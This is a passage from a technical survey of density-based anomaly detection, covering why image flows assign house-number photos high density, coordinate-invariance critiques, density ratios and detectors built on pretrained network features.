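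The success of two-sided tests doesn't show whether the model is at fault. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) devised another test based on the typical set, and take its success to mean that a model can be sound even when density tests fail. Zhang and colleagues reply that such tests may work by correcting the model's errors. If a faulty model gives house numbers too much density, a test that rejects unusually high density will still flag them.

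Nobody knows the true density of CIFAR-10 photographs, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about house numbers can't be tested. It is easier to study why the models assign these images such high density.

### Smooth images are easy to predict

Kirichenko and colleagues studied the layers of a flow called RealNVP. Each layer leaves some pixels unchanged and uses them to predict the others. It subtracts the prediction and multiplies the remainder by a scale, also computed from the unchanged pixels. A larger scale adds to the expansion term and so raises the density, but it also magnifies prediction errors, which push z away from the dense centre of the Gaussian. The density is therefore highest when the scale is large wherever the prediction is accurate. Halving the typical error allows the scale to double, which adds one bit per predicted pixel, close to the whole gap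 between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a network can predict a pixel well without recognising what the picture shows. A flow trained only on clothing predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits just as accurately. House numbers have large patches of a single colour, which makes them easier to predict than most photographs.

If this is the cause, making neighbouring pixels less useful should help. Kirichenko and colleagues changed which pixels each layer predicts, so that information about a pixel couldn't easily reach the layer that predicts it. Separately, they forced the prediction network's internal signal through a bottleneck of as few as 10 numbers. Each change correctly gave Fashion-MNIST higher densities than MNIST. With flows trained on celebrity faces, each narrowed the gap, but SVHN still had slightly higher densities than the faces.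 This is the most direct evidence for any of the accounts, since changing the supposed cause changed the result.

Serrà and colleagues describe the same tendency in terms of complexity, which they measure by an image's file size after standard compression. Across a dozen datasets scored by models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-density and compressed size was below −0.9. Even random noise received steadily higher density as they averaged it over larger blocks of pixels.

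This suggests a correction. Their score is the number of bits per dimension under the model minus the number the compressor needs:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/d − L(x)

L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension. A high score means the model needs more bits to encode the image than a general-purpose compressor does. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, using this score raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. On CIFAR-100, whose images are about as complex as CIFAR-10's, the AUROC rose only from 0.582 to 0.736.

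How well the correction works depends on which dataset is normal, though. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reports results for the same idea with a newer flow and a different compressor. The correction scored 0.782 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but only 0.077 when the normal images were celebrity faces, which was worse than the 0.179 for uncorrected density.

The complexity and pixel-pattern accounts are compatible with each other and with estimation error. They describe which images receive higher density because of the model's tendencies, whether or not a perfect model would share them.

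### Why tables of data rarely show the reversal

If images cause the problem, it should be less common with other kinds of data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a simple normalizing flow on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. They trained it on half of the normal records in each dataset and compared it with 13 other detectors.

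The flow's density had the highest average AUROC, at 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the best competing method and 0.817 for the local outlier factor. It scored below 0.5 on only one dataset (0.465), where eight of the 13 competing methods also did. Kim and colleagues conclude that this dataset is hard for detection methods in general rather than a case of reversal. Plain density also beat the two-sided test on every overall measure.

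They give two reasons for the difference from images. The first is the number of dimensions. For normal data with distribution P and anomalies with distribution Q, a perfect model gives the anomalies a higher average log-density whenever

H(P) − H(Q) > KL(Q‖P)

Entropy is larger for data that is more spread out, and KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P. The reversal can therefore happen only if the anomalies are less spread out than the normal data but not too different from it in other ways.

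Suppose the normal data follow a standard Gaussian P, and the anomalies follow a Gaussian Q with the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.9, which makes its variance 19% lower, much like SVHN's. The anomalies' average log-density under P is then higher than the normal data's by 0.095 per dimension. In 10 dimensions the difference is about 1, less than half the standard deviation of the normal data's log-density (2.2), and the AUROC is 0.37. In 4,096 dimensions the difference is 389, the standard deviation is 45, and the AUROC is almost 0. Both results use the exact density, so estimation error does not cause them.

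To test the effect on images, Kim and colleagues reduced each image to roughly independent components and trained flows on those. The table gives the AUROC of density.

| Normal images | Anomalies | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
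| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |

With fewer components the reversal weakens, as predicted, but never disappears. The weakening is not clear evidence for the prediction, because discarding components removes information, which would push any AUROC toward 0.5. In the last row, the AUROC started above 0.5 and fell toward it.

The second reason is that columns in a table are less strongly related than neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues estimated the number of directions in which the data really vary. The estimate was at most 2% of the number of pixel values for four image datasets, and between 39% and 81% of the number of columns for the four tables they list. Their explanation combines the pixel-pattern account with an argument about dimension that resembles the typical-set account, and it does not require estimation error.

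### Testing the noise instead of the density

Bomatter and colleagues start from the vector z that a flow assigns to an image. If the flow is accurate, a normal image's z is a sample from a standard Gaussian, so its 3,072 entries should look like independent draws from a bell curve. A single image therefore provides thousands of values to test, without the need for a batch of images.

1. Run the flow to turn the image into z.
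2. Compare the sorted entries of z with a standard bell curve, using the Anderson–Darling statistic. It is large if the entries have the wrong mean, spread or shape.
3. Compute the power spectrum of z, which measures how strongly each frequency is present, and divide its standard deviation by its mean. For pure noise the result is about 1, and repeating patterns make it larger.
4. Convert both statistics to ranks among held-out normal images and take the higher rank as the anomaly score.

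The vector of 4,096 ones, which the two-sided density test accepts, would fail both checks. Its entries don't follow a bell curve, and all its power is at a single frequency.

Because each score is the higher of two ranks, flagging every score above the 99th percentile would give a false-alarm rate of about 2% if the two statistics were independent. Bomatter and colleagues therefore set the final cut-off on a second group of normal images. With 5,000 held-out images, their proof guarantees only, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is no more than about 15 percentage points above the target, but the measured rates stayed close to the target.

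They compared the methods on single images, with one flow for each training set. The table gives the AUROC.

| Normal images | Anomalies | Density | Two-sided density | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
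| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

The two-sided test does much better than plain density in the two cases of reversal and slightly worse everywhere else. The images it ranked as most anomalous were mostly simple photographs from CIFAR-10 itself, which contains some plain images with even higher densities than the house numbers.

The noise test scored highest in five of the six comparisons. On CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur or snow, it averaged 0.85, against 0.69 for the two-sided test and 0.59 for density. It was weakest on images with changed contrast, where it scored 0.60 and the two-sided test scored 0.69.

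Bomatter and colleagues blame the density more than the model. The same flow scored 0.105 on SVHN using its density and 0.946 using the noise it maps images to, so it had captured a difference that the density did not reveal. But their results also show estimation error. Even in normal CIFAR-10 images, the flow turns large patches of constant background into visibly patterned noise, which a perfect flow would not do. Some of the house numbers may stand out because of this error.

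### From pixels to activations

The pixel-pattern account should matter less for activations, because units in a fully connected layer, unlike pixels, have no neighbours with similar values. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on 1,792 features from a pretrained image network rather than on pixels, CIFAR-10 had a higher average density than SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.73. Kim and colleagues found no clear reversal in ten sets of image and text features, although the AUROCs ranged from 0.95 down to 0.50. High dimension alone therefore doesn't produce a reversal, because the anomalies also have to fall where the density is high.

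Anomalous inputs sometimes receive higher density than normal ones in activation space, as adversarial images did in Armenta's test on AlexNet's joined hidden layers. A two-sided cut-off, which also flags unusually high density, might have caught some of them, but Armenta did not report one.

Any Gaussian component in a large layer also has an empty centre. In 4,096 dimensions, a component's members should have a Mahalanobis distance of about 64 from its mean, so an activation vector at distance 10 is very unusual, even though an ordinary detector would rate it as extremely normal. A detector can also flag unusually high densities with little change to its lower cut-off. In the standard Gaussian example, splitting a 1% tail mass between the two sides moves the lower log-density cut-off only from −5,919 to −5,929.

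With several components, the check should use the distance to the most likely component rather than the density of the whole mixture. Suppose a broad component has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and an equally common tight component far away has a standard deviation of 0.6. Typical members of the tight component have a log-density of about −3,720, and the empty centre of the broad component has −3,764 (leaving out the equal weights). A two-sided cut-off on density that accepts the typical members would also accept the empty centre.

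The noise test also has a direct equivalent for activations. Subtracting a component's mean from an activation vector and rescaling by the component's full covariance should leave entries that look like independent draws from a bell curve. Bomatter and colleagues tried their method only on images, and it would raise false alarms if normal activations are far from Gaussian. A diagonal covariance would leave correlations in the rescaled vector, so even normal inputs could fail the test for independence. The cut-off would then have to come from held-out activations, as it does in Bomatter and colleagues' calibration, and the test would be somewhat less able to detect anomalies.

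## Changing the coordinates of a perfect density model

One can record a sound's loudness as air pressure or in decibels. Either number determines the other, so both hold the same information, but the density of recorded pressures can rank sounds differently from the density of recorded decibels. Le Lan and Dinh use this fact to argue against density detectors. They assume a perfect model, which gives the exact density of normal data at every point, so a poor fit can't explain the failures they describe.

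### The invariance principle

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat whether it is stored as pixel values, features from a pretrained network or an encrypted file. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a classifier should therefore give it the same label in any of these forms, as long as no information is lost. Le Lan and Dinh propose that, under the same conditions, a continuous invertible change of coordinates should not affect which inputs an anomaly detection method flags.

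Density breaks this principle. If f is the change of coordinates and z = f(x) is the new position of the point x, then the density at z is

p_new(z) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

The determinant measures how much f expands the space around x. A small region keeps the same probability when f maps it, so if f makes its volume ten times larger, its density falls to a tenth. When f expands some places more than others, it can change which of two points has the higher density.

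In one dimension, setting f(x) to the share of normal data below x removes all differences in density. For a standard Gaussian, this sends 0 to 0.5, 2 to 0.977 and 4 to 0.99997. The new values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a density of 1 throughout, so neither a one-sided nor a two-sided density cut-off can tell them apart. In many dimensions, the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement does the same one coordinate at a time. It replaces each coordinate with the share of normal data that has a lower value, counting only data that match the point on all earlier coordinates.

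### Any ranking is possible

Suppose the density p(x) is positive everywhere, and let s(x) be any score that stays above some positive minimum. Le Lan and Dinh prove in their first proposition that some invertible change of coordinates makes the density at each point's new position exactly s(x).

The proof changes only the last of the D coordinates, replacing it with

f(x)_D = ∫ p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt, with t running from 0 to x_D

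The integrand is positive, so the new coordinate increases with the old one and the map is invertible. The other coordinates stay the same, so the determinant is the rate at which the new coordinate increases, p(x)/s(x). Dividing p(x) by this determinant gives the density in the new coordinates, s(x).

The proposition lets us express even an absurd rule as a density cut-off. For example, the earlier rule flags the 5% of a standard Gaussian between −0.063 and 0.063. Let s be 0.1 in that band and 1 elsewhere. The new coordinate is the share of normal data below x, stretched tenfold across the band, so the band has length 0.5 out of a total of 1.45. The density of normal data in this coordinate equals s, so a cut-off of 0.5 flags exactly the band and accepts an activation of 6 or −10.

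Resetting the cut-off would not help, since the false-alarm rate is already 5%. Le Lan and Dinh describe the same construction in any number of dimensions. They lower the density in a ball of normal points containing less than half the probability, so the detector flags the points in the ball and accepts every true anomaly.

Fixing the shape of the distribution in advance does not prevent this. A normalising flow, for instance, learns coordinates in which normal data should follow a standard Gaussian. But Le Lan and Dinh's second proposition shows that for any normal point and any anomaly in two or more dimensions, some continuous invertible map swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

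The proof maps the data to a uniform distribution, then draws a ball around the midpoint of the two points, rescaling the space linearly first if the ball would not fit. It rotates the ball's contents by an angle that depends on the distance from the midpoint, so that the two points make half a turn and trade places while points at the edge do not move. This rotation preserves volume, so the data stay uniform, and undoing the first step restores the original distribution with the densities of the two points exchanged. A two-sided cut-off fails in the same way, because the entropy has not changed.

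### White pixels among black ones

Le Lan and Dinh also give an example with ordinary pixel values. They filled a 125-by-125 image with random pixels, nearly all close to black. A few were white, and even fewer were a dark grey just brighter than the near-black pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a colour range is a box in three dimensions. The last column of the table gives the approximate density after squaring every colour value, a step that is not in their example.

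| Colour | Range of each colour value | Share of pixels | Density | Density after squaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-black | 0 to 10 | 99.89% | 0.0010 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ or more |
| White | 255 to 256 | 0.10% | 0.0010 | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Dark grey | 10 to 11 | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |

Someone looking at the image would notice about 16 white specks on black and probably miss the one or two grey pixels. A density cut-off between 0.0001 and 0.001 flags only the grey pixels. White is a thousand times rarer than near-black, but its box is also a thousand times smaller, so the two densities are equal and even a two-sided cut-off can't separate white from black.

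The paper gives the share of white among the pixels that are not grey as 1001⁻³, but this must be a misprint for 1/1001, the only value that makes the two densities equal. With 1001⁻³, white would have a density of about 10⁻⁹, far below that of grey, and the density cut-off would flag it.

The grey pixels are the rarest, so it is reasonable to flag them, but the detector fails by letting the white pixels pass. Squaring the colour values reverses the result, making white more than a thousand times less dense than grey. This change of coordinates is realistic, since image files usually store something close to the square root of the light's intensity. A detector would therefore flag the white pixels first if it used intensities, but the grey ones first if it used the stored values.

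### Raw activations and their logarithms

*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) points out that a linear change of coordinates preserves the density ranking, because it expands space equally everywhere. This includes the common step of subtracting each activation's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. But the cut-off still has to be adjusted. Doubling all the activations in a layer of 4,096 units lowers every log-density by 2,839, so the old cut-off would flag everything.

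A fitted mixture is less robust than the true density, even to linear changes of coordinates. Rotating the activations can add or remove correlations between coordinates, so a mixture with diagonal covariances can fit well before the rotation and badly after it. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) examines changes to a model's internal coordinates that do not affect what the model computes. It compares scores for telling contexts apart across 15 combinations of model and subject area. Two scores that rotations can't affect had median AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.712, compared with 0.703 for a score that depends on the coordinates. Removing the dependence on rotation therefore reduced performance little or not at all in that test.

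Taking logarithms is a nonlinear change of coordinates. Suppose the logarithm of an activation follows a standard Gaussian. The activations 0.135 and 7.39 have logarithms of −2 and 2, so both have a density of 0.054 on the log scale. To get the densities on the raw scale, we divide 0.054 by each activation, which gives 0.399 and 0.0073. The smaller activation is then about 55 times as dense as the larger one, and as dense as the median activation, 1.

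With a tail mass of 5%, the two scales lead to different detectors.

| Scale used for the density | Activations accepted | Normal values rejected as too low | Normal values rejected as too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0.14 to 7.1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Raw | 0.026 to 5.2 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

The raw-scale detector accepts an activation of 0.05 and flags an activation of 6, while the log-scale detector does the reverse. Both use exact densities and have the intended false-alarm rate. The log scale is the better choice for detecting when a unit has become nearly inactive.

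In a large layer, the effect can reverse a detector's ranking. If a layer has 4,096 independent units of this kind and an anomaly makes every activation 5% weaker, the anomaly's log-density on the log scale is lower by about 5 on average. That is small compared with the standard deviation of 45 among normal data, and the AUROC is 0.53. On the raw scale, the anomaly's log-density is higher by about 205, because weaker activations lie where the raw density is greater, and the AUROC falls to 0.03. The house numbers showed the same kind of reversal, but here the model is exact and the anomaly is no less spread out on the log scale than the normal data.

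In *When Not to Classify*, Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) took logarithms of activations before fitting mixtures to detect adversarial images. Their networks used rectified units, which output zero in place of any negative sum. The logarithm of a positive activation can be any number, so it is better suited to a Gaussian than the raw activation is. They report that taking logarithms improved detection.

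Their improvement probably came from the better fit, not from a new ranking. Their score compares the density of an image's activations under the predicted class with the density under the most likely other class. Taking logarithms of the activations multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the comparison. The factor doesn't cancel in a detector that puts a cut-off on a single density, like I-defender, so taking logarithms there would give both a better fit and a different ranking.

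Activations that are exactly zero also have no logarithm. The usual fix is to add a small constant before taking the log, but the size of the constant is another choice of coordinates. Activations of 0 and 0.01 are 0.095 apart on the log scale with a constant of 0.1, and 2.4 apart with a constant of 0.001.

### Objections to the principle

Abu Zaid (2022), in *The hidden assumptions and pitfalls of density based anomaly detection*, accepts the mathematics but thinks the principle is too strong. Reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had rejected an earlier version of Le Lan and Dinh's paper mainly for the same reason.

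His argument uses an imaginary particle whose state is a number between 0 and 1. This range is divided into ten equal intervals, and the density is uniform except in one of them, where it is half as high. The states in that interval are the anomalies, but nobody knows which interval it is. Scientists can't read a particle's state and can only tell which of two particles has the lower one, so for each particle they record the share of others with a lower state. These records are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whichever interval is sparse, so the scientists couldn't identify it even with unlimited data.

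If the scientists could read the states directly, a histogram would show the sparse interval at once. But a detector that obeys the principle has to give the same answer as it gave for the records, so it still can't find the interval. Abu Zaid shows that for at least one position of the interval, the detector will be right about at most 20% of the region it flags. With a single measurement, an invariant detector that learns from normal data alone can only flag percentiles chosen in advance.

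Equal-tail ranges for single neurons come close to being a detector that doesn't depend on the coordinates. Cutting off 1% at each end accepts the same inputs for raw activations as for their logarithms. But if a neuron's distribution has two peaks, an equal-tail range also accepts values in the empty gap between them. A detector needs some measure of distance or volume to detect that gap, and that measure depends on the coordinates.

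A weaker requirement may be more useful. Shell N°5's *Anomaly Detection and Invertible Reparameterizations* (2020) suggests asking only that the density respect the symmetries known to hold in a given problem. For example, rotating a whole system of particles should not make it anomalous. For activations, the order of a layer's units is irrelevant, and a rotation that the next layer's weights undo does not affect the network's output. Neither reordering nor such a rotation alters the ranking by true density, so a density detector can meet this requirement if its fitting method also respects these symmetries. However, no symmetry determines whether to take logarithms.

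Zhang and colleagues make the more basic objection that if the true density of house numbers is zero, it is zero in all coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images makes the density positive everywhere. This is correct but only partly convincing, because the density at a house number could then be so small that only an extreme change of coordinates would raise it above the density at a normal photograph.

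### The uniform background

The best defence of the density cut-off relies on an assumption about how anomalies are distributed, so density is not a neutral measure of normality. Bishop interpreted the cut-off as comparing the density of normal data with a constant density of anomalies. Järve and colleagues later proved that the cut-off gives the best possible AUROC, assuming that anomalies are uniform in the coordinates used to measure density. Anomalies that are uniform in one set of coordinates are usually not uniform in another.

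Choosing between raw activations and their logarithms therefore means choosing between two guesses about how anomalies are distributed. Suppose all anomalous activations fall between 0.01 and 100. If they are uniform on the log scale, half are below 1, compared with about 1% if they are uniform on the raw scale. An engineer who expects some anomalies to produce activations near zero is closer to the log-scale guess.

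Järve and colleagues suspect that coordinates with uniform anomalies always exist, but leave this for future work. Applying the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement to the anomalies instead of the normal data provides such coordinates, as long as the anomaly density is positive over the whole space and that space has no holes or dents. In the new coordinates, the density of normal data equals the original normal density divided by the anomaly density. Finding the right coordinates thus requires knowing how the anomalies are distributed. Le Lan and Dinh likewise note that one could choose coordinates that make density detection succeed, but only with information that the normal data do not contain.

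A density cut-off can also suit anomalies that are not uniformly distributed. Järve and colleagues' derivation requires any two points with equal normal density to have equal anomaly density. If normal data follow a Gaussian, anomalies from a Gaussian with the same centre and twice the standard deviation in every direction meet this condition. These anomalies are more spread out than the normal data, so flagging low density is again the best possible rule.

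### Ratios of two densities

Another option is to state the guess about anomalies explicitly as a density, and to use the ratio of the normal density to the anomaly density as the score. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same determinant, so the ratio stays the same. In the example with logarithms, suppose the anomalies are uniform on the log scale between 0.01 and 100. Their density on that scale is 0.109, and the normal density at both 0.135 and 7.39 is 0.054, so the ratio is 0.50 at both points. On the raw scale, the normal densities at these points are 0.399 and 0.0073, the anomaly densities are 0.802 and 0.0147, and both ratios are still 0.50.

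Kasieczka and colleagues tested this on simulated data to warn physicists who search particle collisions for unknown particles. Their normal data followed a standard two-dimensional Gaussian, and the anomalies followed the same Gaussian with its mean shifted by 1 in each dimension. They compared a normalising flow's density, the reconstruction error of an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds its input), and a classifier that learns a density ratio.

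In the original coordinates, the flow, the autoencoder and the classifier all worked. When Kasieczka and colleagues replaced each coordinate with the share of normal data below it, the flow and the autoencoder failed to find the anomalies. Under another change, tanh(x + 2), which packs high values close together, both did worse than guessing. The classifier performed equally well throughout. On simulated collisions with realistic measurements, the choice of coordinates mattered less, but they still call its effect "non-negligible".

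The classifier had an advantage, though, because it learned by comparing pure normal data with a mixture in which 10% of the events were anomalies. Someone who has only normal data has to assume the second density. Le Lan and Dinh list several candidates, such as the normal density blurred with noise, or the distribution implied by a general-purpose compressor, as in Serrà and colleagues' correction for image complexity.

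Adversarial images may still look typical of their true class, so the other classes provide a natural second density. Miller and colleagues compared their two-class score with a cut-off on the predicted class's density. For both methods, they estimated densities by placing a small Gaussian on each training point. The table gives AUROCs for one attack on MNIST.

| Harmless images in the test | Density under the predicted class | Score using two classes |
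|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.975 | 0.970 |
| Noisy, after training on noisy images | 0.875 | 0.905 |
| Clean and noisy, after training on clean images | 0.783 | 0.920 |

The single density and the two-class score do equally well on clean images. When some harmless images contain noise that was absent from training, the single density does much worse, perhaps because the noise lowers the density under every class. The two-class score also uses the classifier's own probabilities, so the second density may not explain the whole difference. The score also assumes a particular kind of anomaly and could miss an image unlike any known class.

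A full probabilistic treatment computes the probability that an input is an anomaly. This probability does not depend on the coordinates either, but it requires guessing how common anomalies are and where they fall. Abu Zaid notes that people usually assume anomalies are rare, overlap little with normal data and are not concentrated in one place. These assumptions lead back to a cut-off on the density of normal data. Whether anomalies are concentrated also depends on the coordinates, because the same anomalies can be spread out in one set of coordinates and concentrated in another.

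### From the proofs to real representations

The propositions show that bad coordinates exist, but not that they are common. The map in the first proof uses the exact density of the normal data and the ranking it is meant to produce, and nobody designs features that way. Le Lan and Dinh say that people rarely tamper with input features to mislead density detectors. They worry instead that cameras, file formats and feature extractors change the coordinates in ways nobody has checked.

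In a large layer, even a mild change of coordinates can shift log-densities substantially. Suppose a map stretches the space around one input by 1.1% more in each of 4,096 directions than the space around another. This shifts the difference in their log-densities by about 45, which is about one standard deviation of the log-density for samples from a standard Gaussian with that many dimensions. Small distortions matter if their effects add up across many units, as they did with the 5% weaker activations.

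A network's own layers can produce such distortions. Some units pass their weighted sum (the pre-activation) through the tanh function, which squeezes large values toward −1 and 1. Suppose the pre-activations follow a standard Gaussian. After tanh, the density is 0.40 at the centre but 0.76 for pre-activations of 2 and 0.45 for those of 3. A cut-off that flags the 5% of activations with the lowest density then flags pre-activations within 0.06 of the mean and only a few others, more than 3.1 away. This is nearly the same absurd rule that seemed to need a specially built map. If the standard deviation were below about 0.7, the density after tanh would still peak in the middle. An engineer can avoid the problem by fitting the mixture to the pre-activations.

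Most feature extractors are not invertible, so the principle does not strictly apply to them. A rectified unit sends every negative sum to zero, and a classifier's last hidden layer discards much of the information in the image. Discarding irrelevant detail can improve a detector, and Shell N°5 argues that for images and sound it is probably best to look for a representation that does this before estimating a density. But Le Lan and Dinh show that even a representation holding only the relevant information, with one meaningful property per coordinate, can be stretched to give any density ranking.

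The propositions therefore show that a better density estimate need not make a better detector, though they do not predict that a density detector will fail on a given layer. One quick check is to fit the mixture to both raw and log-transformed activations, set each cut-off on the same held-out inputs, and compare which inputs the two detectors flag. Substantial disagreement means that the choice of coordinates affects which inputs are flagged, although both fits would have to be good to rule out estimation error. Deciding which detector is better still requires examples of anomalies or a defensible guess about them. Järve and colleagues measured how well density works on the features of a trained image network.

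## Density over the features of pretrained image networks

Density detectors have done best on features, the activations of a late layer in a network pretrained on images. Such a network discards much of the pixel detail that gives images of house numbers a higher density than the training photographs, and it usually places images of the same class close together. The density model then describes a few hundred or a few thousand numbers per image instead of every pixel.

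*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) uses one of the simplest density models, a mixture with one Gaussian per class. After training a classifier, the method runs the training images through it once more and computes the mean and covariance of each class's features. The density of a new image is the sum of these Gaussians, each weighted by its class's share of the training data. The fit does not need EM because the labels show which component each training image belongs to. The method scores every image by its total density over all classes, whereas I-defender uses only the mixture of the predicted class.

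### Feature collapse

A classifier only has to separate the classes in its training data, so it may discard information that would distinguish those classes from anything else. The features of an unfamiliar image can then fall among those of a known class, a failure known as feature collapse.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on only three of CIFAR-10's classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the normal images with an AUROC of just 0.537. A better density model would probably not have helped much, because training didn't require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

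Mukhoti and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by limiting how much the network can change distances:

K₁ d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K₂ d(x₁, x₂)

Here f(x) is the feature vector of image x, and d is a distance between images or between feature vectors. The lower limit keeps the feature vectors of different images apart, and the upper limit stops a small change to an image from causing a large change in its features.

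They encouraged both limits with residual connections and spectral normalisation. Residual connections add each block's input to its output, so a block computes x + g(x). *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines spectral normalisation as dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. If g at least halves every distance, the whole block can shrink or stretch any distance by at most half.

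The guarantee is limited because dividing by the largest singular value only stops g from stretching distances. It still allows g(x) = −x, which preserves distances but cancels x completely when added to it. A network that reduces 3,072 pixel values to a few hundred features must also map some different images to the same point.

The two choices can still help in practice. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) tests them with a different uncertainty method on a toy problem with two crescents of points. The model was confident even far from the data when it used an ordinary feature extractor, but its uncertainty was close to ideal with residual connections and spectral normalisation.

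### Results with one Gaussian per class

Mukhoti and colleagues compared feature density with the classifier's own uncertainty about which class to choose, and with an ensemble of separately trained classifiers (five for CIFAR, three for ImageNet). The table gives AUROCs, using the better of the ensemble's two scores.

| Normal images | Anomalies | Classifier's uncertainty | Feature density | Ensemble |
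|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.831 | 0.830 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.555 |

Density beat the single classifier's uncertainty in every row and roughly matched or beat the ensemble, which takes several times as much compute to train and run. The scores in the last row are still poor. ImageNet-O is a deliberately hard test because it contains images of other classes that an earlier classifier had confidently mislabelled.

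The evidence that the distance limits caused the improvement is indirect. VGG-16, an older network with neither residual connections nor spectral normalisation, scored 0.517 on ImageNet-O, against 0.594 and 0.632 for two networks that had both. But those two networks also differ from VGG-16 in other ways, and Mukhoti and colleagues note that residual connections may help without spectral normalisation.

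Density is also better than the classifier's uncertainty at separating unfamiliar images from ambiguous but familiar ones, because uncertainty is high for both. Mukhoti and colleagues showed this with a collection that held 60 ambiguous handwritten digits for every clear one. They repeatedly selected images, added them to the training set with their labels and retrained the classifier. Selecting the images with the lowest density gave 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images, while selecting those with the highest uncertainty never got much above 50%.

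The introductory book *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) still recommends the method as easier to implement than an earlier alternative.

### Likelihood from a diffusion model

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gaussians with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data and can represent distributions of almost any shape.

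1. Run the normal images through a pretrained encoder, a network that turns each image into a feature vector z.
2. Add different amounts of random noise to these vectors, and train a second network to estimate, at each noise level, the direction in which the density rises fastest.
3. For a new image, use these directions to move z along a smooth path from time 0 to time 1. If the model is accurate, the paths of normal images end at samples from a simple Gaussian.
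4. Compute the log-density from the end of the path and the expansion along it:

log p(z) = log p₁(z₁) + ∫ ∇·f(zₜ, t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

5. Flag the image if its log-density is below the cut-off.

z₁ is the end of the path, p₁ is the density of the simple Gaussian, and f is the velocity along the path. The divergence ∇·f measures how fast neighbouring points spread apart. As in a normalising flow, expansion on the way to the Gaussian raises the density at the starting point. An exact divergence needs a derivative for every dimension, so Ding and colleagues estimate it with random vectors. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card.

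A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10's pixels gave images of house numbers higher density than CIFAR-10 images, just as flows do. A diffusion model trained on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier mostly gave CIFAR-10 images the higher density. Moving from pixels to features therefore removed the reversal, which using a newer kind of density model had not done on its own.

### The choice of encoder

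For the main tests, the normal images came from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The anomalies came from ImageNet-O and three easier collections: close-up textures, photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist website, and a varied set called OpenImage-O. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four anomaly sets. The "with class" version gives the diffusion model the classifier's predicted class. The Mahalanobis detector also uses labels, while the nearest-neighbour detector does not.

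| Encoder | Diffusion density | Diffusion density, with class | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.952 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.925 |
| Swin | 0.916 | 0.920 | 0.922 | 0.922 |
| DeiT | 0.829 | 0.838 | 0.850 | 0.855 |
| RepVGG | 0.820 | 0.834 | 0.861 | 0.878 |
| ResNet-50d | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| BiT | 0.817 | 0.828 | 0.866 | 0.852 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | – | – | 0.931 |
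| DINO | 0.872 | – | – | 0.873 |
| MAE | 0.638 | – | – | 0.666 |

The last three encoders learned without labels. On ViT, the version with classes had the best average of all the methods Ding and colleagues compared, narrowly ahead of ViM (0.962), which combines features with the classifier's outputs. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it missed 17% of the anomalies on ViT and 66% on ResNet-50d.

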